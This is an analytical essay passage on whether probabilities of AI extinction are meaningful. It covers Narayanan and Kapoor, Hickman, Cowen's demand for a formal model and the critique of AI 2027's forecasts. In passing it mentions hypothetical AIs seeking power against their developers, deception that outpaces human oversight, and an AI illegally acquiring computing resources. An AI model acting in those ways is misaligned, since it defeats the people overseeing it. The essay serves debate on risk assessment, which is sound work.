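One commenter said that weak advocates invite this treatment by making amazing claims with little support, which leaves them open to every objection. The author answered that careful advocates are treated no better, so people who doubt the standard view drift towards the extreme version. Another commenter said the pattern is easy to spot in politics but hard in a rigorous subject, where the demands may closely resemble the ones that accepted ideas have to meet. If so, an accuser should name an accepted idea that would fail the same demand.

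### Three ways to get a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster trying to justify a probability to a sceptic can only appeal to past cases, a theory or personal judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the past records of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they pick, which is good enough for them. Political events are harder to predict this way. In 2015, someone estimating whether Greece would leave the euro could have compared it with failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether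 people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Theory can help estimate the risk from asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Forecasts of AI risk have no comparable evidence. Some people assume that a human-level AI would need as much computing power as the brain, but they have to guess how much the brain uses. Even if both guesses are right, they don't show whether people would lose control of such an AI.

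That leaves judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor call it the best exercise of its kind. These were the participants' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
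|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and wipe people out by accident, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

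Narayanan and Kapoor think even the best forecasting record isn't a reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. If someone who was good at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it.

They also argue that a good record can hide a habit of exaggerating rare risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F reports them exactly, while G never reports less than 1%. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, F would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. With a logarithmic score, F would need about a hundred million.

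This calculation overstates the problem because it has F and G forecasting different events, nearly all of them ordinary. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either score, since good or bad luck would affect both. Testing G only on rare events would take even fewer. Suppose G says 1% for each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. If 1% were right, about three of them should happen, and the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. So people can catch a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks by asking enough questions about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about aliens still stands, because a good record on rare floods and coups wouldn't show that someone understands AI.

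They give several reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and among people who work on AI safety, a high P(doom) has become a sign of commitment. The logarithmic score also imposes an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens, which encourages people to lean towards the high end of their range.

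Narayanan and Kapoor accept assigning probabilities to unique events, and largely agree with an essay in which Alexander defends doing so. But they object to governments using AI extinction probabilities to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on the open release of AI models. They hold that a state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and that a forecaster's unexplained number can't meet that requirement.

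### Applying the test to them

Their general standard is that a government shouldn't restrict people based on a probability unless someone can support the estimate with relevant past cases, a tested theory or a track record on similar questions.

They do apply a similar standard to other subjects. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) cites their earlier paper "Against Predictive Optimization", which lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, including predictions of crime and child maltreatment. Because they also criticise predictions of crime, they resemble Shalizi more than the Science Czar.

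Other cases are harder for Narayanan and Kapoor. One reader of their 2024 essay asked what we would say if a large part of the national security community estimated about a 5% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in the coming year. Only one country has ever used nuclear weapons in war, and there is no theory from which to calculate the risk, but the reader thought it would be absurd for policymakers to ignore the figure as unscientific. The reader made Alexander's complaint without using his phrase, saying that some people become "pedantic hyperfrequentists only during conversations about AI impact forecasts". Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a government can worry about nuclear war without a number. They praise the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction for leaving numbers out, though they strongly disagree with it.

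The standard most undermines their own claim that restricting AI development is not only unnecessary but "likely to increase" existential risk. They say they will argue for this in a later essay. The claim is about how the probability of an unprecedented event would change, and they offer no past cases, theory or track record for it. They also remark that the 15% given by Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was about a thousand times too high for anyone they would call a techno-optimist. That puts their threshold for optimism at about 0.015%, or 1 in 7,000, which they don't explain either. Another reader asked whether uncertainty doesn't apply to both sides of the argument.

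Letting companies build whatever they like also depends on a belief about the risk, either that it is small or that the government can deal with it later. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, rather than inaction. The reader who had asked about uncertainty replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high. This is a good objection, because a measure that is worthwhile when the risk is zero may be far too weak when it is 10%.

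The same standard can also block rules that have nothing to do with extinction. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, which calls estimates of extinction risk "not meaningful" for lack of past data, alongside Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics. Helberg said there wasn't enough evidence of discrimination by AI to justify acting on it. Narayanan and Kapoor aren't responsible for his opinion, but people who hold extinction policy to a demanding standard should decide whether they would accept that standard when Helberg applies it to discrimination.

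### The reply from Metaculus

That August, Molly Hickman (2024) defended the numbers in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman, a technical product manager at Metaculus, had previously worked for the institute that ran the tournament. She said the views were her own.

She first argues that words are worse than numbers. She cites a study that asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "almost certainly" meant to them, and their answers varied widely. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are vague in this way when they call the risk "negligible". The criticism is slightly unfair, since they had written that policies should help *even if* the risk is negligible.

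She also argues that it is useful to see how people's estimates change, because the sizes of the changes show who was more surprised by an event. Suppose you put the risk of extinction at one in a million and she puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. You had given this a 1% chance, so you raise your estimate to one in a thousand. She had given it 80%, so she raises hers only to 10.2%.

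The numbers in this example can't all be right. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise your risk to one in a thousand already adds one in 100,000, which is ten times the one in a million you started with. Hickman also calls the rise tenfold when it is a thousandfold. Starting from one in 10,000 would fix both mistakes. They don't harm her argument, and even help it a little, because readers could never have caught them if she had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely".

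Her real-life example is the war in Ukraine. On 11 December 2021, Metaculus opened a question about whether Russia would invade before 2023. Four days later the forecasters' combined estimate was 34%, and a *Foreign Policy* headline said Moscow probably wouldn't move. The estimate was 45% on 28 January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters did better than the headlines she quotes, but this is only one question, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that trained forecasters do well on geopolitics.

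Nuclear war is a better comparison for Hickman's purposes. She cites James Acton, who wrote that forecasting nuclear use today is about as hard as predicting a current American election using only results from before the electoral system changed in 1804. He thought people should still try, because they learn something from asking how particular events would change the odds. Hickman argues that policymakers benefit most from finding the events that would come before a catastrophe, and that the exact spread of P(doom) estimates matters less.

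The Princeton researchers distrusted the tournament because repeating it might give different numbers. She called this a feature, since forecasts should change with the evidence. She is right if the numbers change because of new information. But the researchers also meant that different wording could change the numbers, which would not reflect anything new about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would increase the risk, and Hickman asked by how much. They could decline to give a figure, since they think such figures are unreliable, but nobody can weigh the increase against the benefits of the restriction without at least a rough estimate of its size.

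### Numbers for things that have never happened

A later LessWrong post, *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, restates part of the Princeton case in Bayesian terms. It calls a probability "canonical" if reasonable people who start from different theories would reach nearly the same figure given the evidence. The chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike is canonical even though nobody has observed one, because every new measurement of an orbit is evidence about it.

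The author thinks AI catastrophe is different. Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die of something. Yudkowsky answered with a parody about an asteroid that promises immortality. The author argues that both pictures fit everything that has happened so far, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to one and people's odds barely change. New events may even push people's views further apart. If a model finds many unknown security flaws, one person might see a growing danger and another a helpful tool.

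A commenter objected that aliens who had never seen a meteor hit a planet could still work out what a moon-sized one would do. The commenter added that arguments about AI doom rely on facts about algorithms and economics that others can check, so an ideal reasoner ought to be able to settle the matter. The author agreed about the meteor, because the aliens would already know how gravity works, but said that in the case of AI the mechanism itself is disputed. The author is too pessimistic in treating the two sides' predictions as identical. They may differ slightly, and slight differences add up, as Kokotajlo said about each day without a second coming, though this could take more time than we have.

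None of this favours low estimates, since the argument that no probability of AI catastrophe is canonical applies to one in a million as much as to 50%. The author proposes that people with different estimates agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower everyone's estimate. The example is an AI that illegally acquires $100 million worth of computing resources on its own.

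Some people prefer a range of probabilities to a single number. In the LessWrong discussion *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented*, one participant argued that the range should widen steadily the more unprecedented an event is. Forecasters have shown they can be precise about some subjects, but no one knows how far this extends to superintelligence. Another participant complained that a range isn't a probability, and that someone who gives a range is refusing to name a median.

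### People who make the accusation

Both sides of the alignment debate use Alexander's phrase. In 2022 Rob Bensinger used it to defend Yudkowsky, who had credited himself, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei with a good "track record" based on predictions they had made in words. A critic, Jotto, objected that "track record" should be reserved for forecasts like those on Metaculus. When the researcher Ben Garfinkel used Yudkowsky's verbal predictions to argue that his record was bad, Jotto shared the argument approvingly. Bensinger said that Jotto's rule had already sounded "a heck of a lot like an isolated demand for rigor", and that Jotto should at least apply it consistently.

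If Bensinger described the exchange accurately, the accusation was fair, because the standard was clear, Jotto had accepted a claim that failed it, and the stakes were the same in both cases. This doesn't show that Yudkowsky's record is good, since Jotto could also have become consistent by rejecting both claims.

Belrose later made the accusation of an isolated demand for rigor from the other side of the debate, when she and a critic argued over the words "no evidence" in her paper's title. It didn't help either of them measure the evidence they disagreed about.

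Others have used the phrase more gently. In 2022, a reviewer of a long research report asked for a more formal review process. The reviewer acknowledged that this was an isolated demand for rigor, since few similar organisations had such a process, but said a report of this scope might deserve it. The alignment researcher Neel Nanda, confused by a post about thought experiments in which tiny chances of enormous outcomes dominate a decision, asked its author, "Is your complaint that this is an isolated demand for rigor?" A question like this lets the other person explain why the case is special, which an accusation usually doesn't.

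### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they think the case is special. In a footnote, they admit that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but deliberately leave these out. They say the burden of evidence is "asymmetric" because people are using high estimates to argue for policies that restrict freedom. They would want to examine low estimates just as closely if anyone used those to justify restrictions.

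*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how much liberty people should give up because of expert forecasts, and recommends dismissing long-range forecasts made with low confidence. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticises the assumption that if bad events of one size have happened, an unprecedented event orders of magnitude worse must have at least a 1% or 5% chance. If this criticism is right, people who settle on "a few per cent" to sound modest are making a strong claim without realising it.

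The strength of these arguments depends on the policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of $1,000 trillion. A rule that makes companies test models and report accidents costs $10 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk. It is worth having if the probability of catastrophe is above

$10 billion / (0.01 × $1,000 trillion) = 0.1%

A long halt to AI development costs $50 trillion and removes half the risk, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of extinction is above 10%. The median superforecaster (0.38%) and the median AI expert (3%) should then both support the rule and oppose the halt, even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight. Only people near the ends of the table would disagree. Someone whose estimate ranges from 0.01% to 20% couldn't decide on either policy by arithmetic. Assigning a burden of proof is one way to decide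 what happens in that case.

Narayanan and Kapoor would leave people free until someone justifies restricting them. This principle is sensible for the halt, which would cost a great deal and be hard to defend to those who lost by it. It is much less convincing for the testing rule, and they seem to agree, since they are willing to accept policies that do little harm if the risk turns out to be small. Supporters of restrictions can also appeal to the stakes, because a government can lift a mistaken restriction but nobody can undo an extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes even a tiny chance that God exists decisive. The comparison works against people who multiply a one-in-a-billion chance by all the lives that might ever exist, but not against someone who thinks the risk is 10%, or against the calculation above, which weighs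 a finite loss against a cost.

Some people who are very worried about AI still sympathise with the demand for evidence. One of them compared science to a court, which throws out even informative rumours because everyone has to be able to trust the verdict. This standard delays agreement. The chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how far carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, about eighty years before most scientists agreed that it would. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* thought it was a mistake to assume that people with such cautious habits accept that the risk is high and then behave foolishly. These people may regard a colleague's 10% estimate as a guess that nobody has yet established.

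The accusation can also be used to excuse weak evidence. Governments fund public television without proof of its value, but that doesn't show that air strikes work, and loose estimates of nuclear risk don't make estimates of AI risk any better. Asking more of everyone can also fix an uneven standard. In an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about how much to spend on AI risk, a sceptic said that if high uncertainty were no obstacle, he could persuade his opponent to fund anything, since he could produce "highly uncertain arguments for almost everything". Only pointing out that other causes also lack good evidence gives him no reason to fund this one over the rest.

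The AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply objects to a related step, in which people classify some dangers as "speculative risk" and then give the whole category low priority. A risk may be speculative only because nobody has studied it much, and that could be a reason to study it sooner.

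Narayanan and Kapoor came close to saying what evidence would satisfy them, which the Science Czar never did. In 2024, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters collectively put the chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they agreed with this forecast, they would support making the safe transition to AGI a global priority. They didn't agree, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought exam results couldn't show even whether AI would replace workers. They preferred forecasts about real tasks, such as how differently people do their jobs with AI, but didn't say which results on such tasks would be enough. If they did, and stuck to it when the results arrived, comparing them to the Czar would be unfair.

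## Asking for a formal model: economists, forecasters and AI 2027

Narayanan and Kapoor never said exactly which results would change their minds. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, was more specific. In 2023 he asked people who fear extinction from AI for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk is high. His first essay on the subject had instead argued that nobody can know how AI will turn out.

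### Radical agnosticism

That essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), came out on 27 March, and The Free Press later reprinted it as *There is no turning back on AI* (Cowen, 2023). In the reprint, Cowen argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of AI. He thinks people who argue themselves into worrying about extinction have fallen for "an illusion of predictability". In his view, people grow gloomier the longer they think about an open future, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how a society would hold together. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He still supported work on alignment and had funded some of it.

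He expected readers to ask whether they should board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. He answered that they could not stay on the ground. Americans had lived through decades of relative safety and slow technological change, and he thought that period was ending whatever anyone did about AI. He concluded that "we should take the plunge," since going ahead would at least bring something in return, including help with other dangers and a longer period of American power.

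### The alien starship

Scott Alexander answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". Alexander said he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's case, and he considered three possibilities.

Cowen might mean that very few things could kill humanity, so we should assume that AI won't unless there is a strong argument that it will. Alexander asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody has a record of earlier starships, but few people would take this as a reason to relax. Someone could point out that none of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone. Alexander could reply that in about a dozen cases a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one, such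 as *Homo erectus* after *Homo habilis*, and the earlier one died out each time. This is reference class tennis again, and Alexander thought Cowen had given no argument for preferring one class to another.

Cowen might instead mean that extinction is one of many possibilities, so that if there are a hundred, it has a 1% chance. This makes the same mistake as treating every restaurant in Bob's neighbourhood as equally likely. By that reasoning, anyone could make the alien ship look safer by thinking of more reasons the aliens might have come, such as to do research, to work as missionaries or to buy uranium.

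The third possibility was a rule that nobody should believe in a danger without proof. Alexander recalled doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, although they also had no evidence that it didn't.

Alexander put the chance that AI causes extinction at 33%, and complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean either 33% or 1%. He added that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a 50% probability. This applies the principle of indifference to "yes" and "no", which fits badly with his objection to counting scenarios. But his argument requires only the weaker claim that ignorance is no reason to prefer a low number. A reader of another reply to Cowen pointed out that real ignorance about whether AI is safe ought to make optimists more worried and pessimists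 less so.

The name fits Cowen's remark that all possibilities are distant, but not his whole essay. He also wanted to go ahead with AI because he thought the quiet period was over anyway, and Alexander's reply doesn't address that argument. The argument relies on Cowen's own forecasts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, that AI will help with other dangers, and that countries won't cooperate to slow it down. If nobody can predict the medium term, he can't either. His agnosticism is an isolated demand for rigor, because he applies it to forecasts of extinction but not to his own.

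### The missing paper

That April, Cowen moved from agnosticism to asking for a formal model (Marginal Revolution 2023). He asked GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper on AGI risk, one with "a formal model or calibration of some sort" showing that the risk is fairly high. GPT-4 named a 2018 paper on malicious uses of AI and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is not a refereed article, and Cowen took the answer as close to "nothing". He had also asked people who ought to know, and one answered "zero".

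He argued that if the chance of catastrophe is 99%, or even 30%, someone should be able to model how the pieces fit together. He said people who think the world is at stake should be obsessed with producing such a model, if only to convince everyone else. He asked what a young person should infer from the lack of one, especially when those people call themselves rationalists. He granted that none of this made their claims wrong. He had looked at three papers, including Carlsmith's report, and said they were "not close to counting" as such a model.

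Richard Ngo, who was then at OpenAI and had written another of the three, agreed that alignment researchers had done too little to set out their arguments in formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case. But he didn't think a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to establish as a credible scientific hypothesis that AIs might come to seek power against their developers' wishes. He thought anyone who accepted this would want to investigate further, whether they considered it 10% or 90% likely.

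Cowen repeated the request on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, quotes him as saying that in about 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". He contrasted AI with Covid and climate change, where people can look at many models, judge them, and test them against data. According to the episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also thought people worried about AI were too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that was far from certain.

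This demand is less isolated than Cowen's agnosticism. He said that on almost any other subject Alexander would cite a great many published models, so Cowen was asking rationalists to meet a standard they normally respect. The demand also need not contradict what he had written in March, since someone who thinks the future can't be foreseen may reasonably ask people who claim to foresee it how they do so. One reader of the forum post took the agnosticism further and called any mathematical model at this stage "pretense of knowledge". The phrase comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, and Cowen himself had urged people to listen to their "inner Hayekian".

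But the comparison with Covid assumes that the danger resembles something people have already measured. Another reader imagined someone ten million years ago trying to model the threat that chimpanzees' descendants would pose to ground sloths' descendants. The two animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could crush a chimpanzee. With no trend of rising sloth deaths to extrapolate, the forecaster would have had to make up a story in which the chimpanzees' descendants invented weapons.

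A third reader saw a narrower use for mathematics, in working out how much ability a self-improving system gains from each round of effort. A compiler, which is a program that turns code into something a computer can run, can compile a better version of itself and use that version to compile the next, but the gains shrink with each round. In the game Factorio, mining machines supply the material for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. The reader offered $300 for an explicit model of which case AI resembles. This seems a better request than Cowen's, because it is about one premise on which Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed since 2008, rather than about how the world ends.

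Someone sent Cowen a simple model in which alignment improves at first, then falls quickly once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee it. By the sender's account, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence, which is consistent with his earlier request for models tested against data.

### Six sliders

Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) made a fuller attempt in August with *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turned Carlsmith's six premises into a program that anyone could run in a web browser. They had already seen a model help settle a dispute among environmental groups, oil companies and fishermen, who had argued for decades about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Once they had a model whose assumptions they could discuss, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan.

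Martin and colleagues' program lets the user set a probability for each premise with a slider, then multiplies the probabilities as Carlsmith did. The user can also bring in estimates from the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to comment on his report, whose median total was 9.15%. A separate part covers arguments that don't depend on the six premises. One is that humans displaced other species, so a more intelligent "second species" might displace us. Others are that detailed predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, and that forecasters tend to overestimate new technologies. The user decides how much risk these arguments imply and how much weight to give them, and the program combines everything into one figure.

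The program can also replace each probability with a range as wide as the disagreement among the reviewers. The forum writer Froolow had already done this with Carlsmith's numbers and concluded that the risk was lower than Carlsmith thought. When Martin and colleagues widened the ranges, their median estimate also fell, from 5% to about 0.75%, but they explained why this drop is not reassuring.

The reason is easier to see with two steps than with six. Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to happen, each with a probability of 50%, so that the total is 25%. Now suppose we are unsure of those probabilities, and each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. There are four combinations:

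- 10% × 10% = 1%
- 10% × 90% = 9%
- 90% × 10% = 9%
- 90% × 90% = 81%

The median has dropped to 9%, but the average is still 25%, and the average is what matters to someone deciding what to do. If we reverse the example so that *survival* requires two things to go right, the median chance of survival is 9%. Catastrophe then looks 91% likely, although its average chance is still 75%. Being less sure seems to make the world safer in the first version and more dangerous in the second, but it doesn't change the real risk in either.

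Wider ranges do matter for some questions. Astronomers estimate how many civilisations in our galaxy we could detect by multiplying several very uncertain factors. The probability that there are none depends on the low end of the range, and more uncertainty makes it more likely that we are alone.

The average stays at 25% only if the two uncertain numbers are unrelated. If both are 10% or both are 90%, their product is either 1% or 81%, and the average rises to 41%. Soares had raised this kind of connection between steps with Carlsmith. Martin and colleagues wrote that the estimates are probably connected, but their program treats them as independent, so it may understate the risk for anyone who agrees with Soares.

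One commenter hoped the program would settle a Manifold bet on whether Cowen would publicly accept, by 15 October 2023, that somebody had built an "actual mathematical model". Another participant thought Cowen should accept this. The program followed a causal chain, and for the political steps an honest modeller has to ask experts. There are equations for nuclear fission but none for whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a bomb, and people do not conclude from this that the subject lacks models.

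Someone else predicted that Cowen would want an account of the incentives of AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AIs themselves, and would see "misaligned AI can cause catastrophes" as the vague part that still needed a model. This is the better reading of Cowen, who had already rejected Carlsmith's report in April. The program showed that Froolow's reassuring result was an illusion. Anyone can verify this without having a view about AI, but the numbers that mattered still came from people's opinions.

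In a later post, *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk*, a blogger wrote that people worried about AI had mostly ignored Cowen's challenge. The blogger had at first seen no point in taking it up, because the argument seemed clear without a model, a modeller could get any result he liked, and Cowen didn't seem open to persuasion. The second reason is a serious one, and the next model to attract Cowen's attention drew the same complaint.

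### A curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, is a story with forecasting models attached. Alexander wrote much of the story, which describes month by month how AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and then automates the whole economy within a year or two. One of the models starts from the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes about half the time. If the horizon keeps growing, one can estimate when AIs will handle tasks that take people weeks or months.

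A physicist who blogs as titotal examined the models in June 2025. Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025) quotes one of his main objections, that the forecasters gave about a 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve that is certain to reach infinity within a couple of years, almost regardless of how capable AIs are now.

An example with invented numbers shows how a curve can do this. Suppose the time horizon takes three months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 3, 2.7, 2.43 months and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 months, so the horizon reaches infinity by then. The first *n* doublings take 30 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The table compares this with ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes three months, and gives the time needed to reach tasks of 128 hours, or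 about three working weeks.

| Horizon today | Ordinary exponential | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 21 months | 16 months |
| One second | 56 months | 26 months |
| One nanosecond | 146 months | 30 months |

On the accelerating curve, an AI that can work for a billionth of a second is 14 months behind one that can work for an hour. The forecast depends mostly on the assumption that doublings speed up, and hardly at all on measurements of today's systems.

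Reaching infinity isn't absurd in itself, because an AI that could finish any task a person can would have no longest task. But it is hard to tell from early data whether we are on such a curve, and two forecasters could fit the same early measurements equally well and make very different predictions. With these numbers, starting from one hour, the ordinary curve reaches 4 hours after six months and the accelerating one reaches 4.3. After a year they reach 16 and 29 hours, and after two years 256 hours and roughly 40,000 hours, which is about twenty years of full-time work.

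This is why titotal asked for more than a good fit. He didn't object to modeling "one very narrow slice of the possibility space" if the model's builders made this clear. But people who want others to take the result seriously need evidence that theirs is the right slice, and he thought the forecasters had tried and failed to provide it. His demand for rigor wasn't isolated, because it applies to any forecast that depends on extending a curve, including a reassuring one, and because he tied it to a particular assumption that its defenders could support or drop.

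Eli Lifland, who worked on the timelines model, checked titotal's article for errors before it came out. He also released an updated version of the model in early June, when most of the article was already written. titotal thought the update dealt with some of his objections but that most still stood. They were at least arguing about the same equations, as Cowen had said he wanted.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* defends the forecasters. Its author agrees that they should answer most of titotal's objections and can improve the model where they can't, and he sees this as the system working as designed. But he thinks titotal required the forecast to meet the standards of physics before anyone could use it to make life decisions. He argues that people have to make those decisions anyway, and do better if forecasters share their probabilities and reasons. This is a good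 argument for publishing a rough forecast, but it doesn't help someone decide how far to rely on this one. That depends partly on whether 40% of the probability rests on a curve that barely responds to the data.

Cowen called titotal's critique "excellent" and took it to show that the forecasters should have submitted their work to a journal. The defender was baffled, since the work had just received a long, careful public review. A commenter replied that referees would have caught the problems before publication, when fewer people had read the forecast. Another participant, on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought referees would also have made the forecasters say at the outset that their dates rested on their own judgement, and suspected that no reputable journal would have published the forecast at all. A 34-minute video about *AI 2027*, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours made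 for $160,000, doesn't mention that the dates rested on the forecasters' judgement.

Cowen had asked for refereeing in 2023, so he wasn't changing his standard. But he accepted titotal's critique without asking whether anyone had refereed it. The difference is partly fair, because a reader can check for himself that a curve goes to infinity, whereas he has to trust many judgements at once to accept a forecast of superintelligence. But his acceptance of the critique also shows that Cowen can recognise good work on a model without a journal's help, which weakens his case for treating the lack of refereed papers as a bad sign.

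Cowen later signed a statement about AI with hundreds of economists, AI researchers and technology executives. According to a Cato Institute podcast, the signatories agreed that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, which could bring "untold riches" and large-scale job losses. Signing it wasn't a concession to the people who tried to meet his challenge, because he had already called AI a transformational technology in March 2023, and the podcast's summary of the economic points doesn't mention extinction.

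### What counts as evidence

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a broader complaint about arguments that AGI will arrive soon. It objects to persuading people with stories, as *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* do, because someone else can always write the story with a different ending. In a parable from the latter, a king threatens to execute alchemists who fail to make gold from lead, and they try anyway. The post's author assumed that the gold stood for godlike AI because both were impossible to make, then found that Yudkowsky and Soares meant alignment.

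The author also distrusts models built for the occasion, because putting invented numbers into a model doesn't make them less invented. When a city council considers a railway, supporters and opponents each produce a forecast, and each side gets the answer it wants by changing its assumption about how many drivers will switch to trains. The author's third complaint is that people use evidence for one thing to support another, as when they treat METR's results on programming tasks as evidence about everything else. On 29 January 2026 the author added a clarification that "evidence" here means the kind that evidence-based policy requires, not intuition and anecdote, and that results should survive wider scrutiny and replication.

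One reader pointed out that the post's case against the *AI 2027* model consisted of links to two blog posts, not the "academic consensus" the post's author had asked for. The author conceded that the critics weren't a consensus either, but took the lack of academic interest in the model as a sign that scientists didn't think it worth building on. That is weak evidence, since they may not have looked at it.

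In a longer exchange, a commenter argued that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and that if nobody has solid evidence, doing nothing isn't evidence-based either. The author replied that the real alternative to spending money on AI was spending it on something with good evidence behind it, such as global health. This is a fair answer about a donor's budget, but it works less well for a government deciding whether to regulate AI companies, because rejecting a rule doesn't put a well-tested one in its place.

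The commenter also denied that the better-supported option is always better. A share that will very probably return 1% to 2% is more certain than one that will return 0% to 10%, but most people would expect more from the less certain share. Another participant objected that people pick the projects with the highest estimates, and very uncertain estimates are often high by luck. As a rule of thumb, if one estimate is ten times less certain than another, it should count for a hundred times less.

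The rule holds only under some conditions. A standard correction for a noisy estimate is to multiply it by V/(V + N), where V is the variance in projects' true value and N is the variance of the estimate's error. Because N is a variance, ten times the typical error makes it a hundred times larger. If V is 1 and N rises from 100 to 10,000, the multiplier falls from 1/101 to 1/10,001, almost a hundredfold. But if N rises from 0.01 to 1, it falls only from 99% to 50%, and an AI project that looked three times as good as a health project would still look better after the correction. The commenter accepted that advocates of work on AI often forget to make such a correction, and argued only that the uncertain option could still be the better choice after it.

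The author applied the same standard to every cause that wanted the forum's money, so it wasn't isolated in the usual sense. But the author also asserted that most work on AI risk wouldn't achieve anything and might do harm, and offered no replicated studies to support this. The commenter agreed that people overlook the danger of doing harm, so the claim went unchallenged. The author was willing to prepare for AI threats under a general policy like Finland's *huoltovarmuus*, which keeps essential services running in unforeseen emergencies. Governments adopt such policies without first proving that a particular emergency will happen.

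The two spent much of the thread on the word "evidence". The author used it to mean results from sound studies that had stood up to criticism, and compared accepting anything less with accepting the existence of life as evidence for creationism. The commenter used it to mean anything that ought to shift a person's opinion, so METR's measurements counted even if they were weak. If they had dropped the word, they could have agreed at once that no replicated study shows AGI is near, and that METR's results should shift people's opinions somewhat. They would still have had to argue about how far, and about how sure anyone needs to be before acting. The commenter did point out that the post was using the word in a special sense, but the author called this "splitting hairs".

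## Insider vocabulary and unanswered objections: the 2023 Bankless interview

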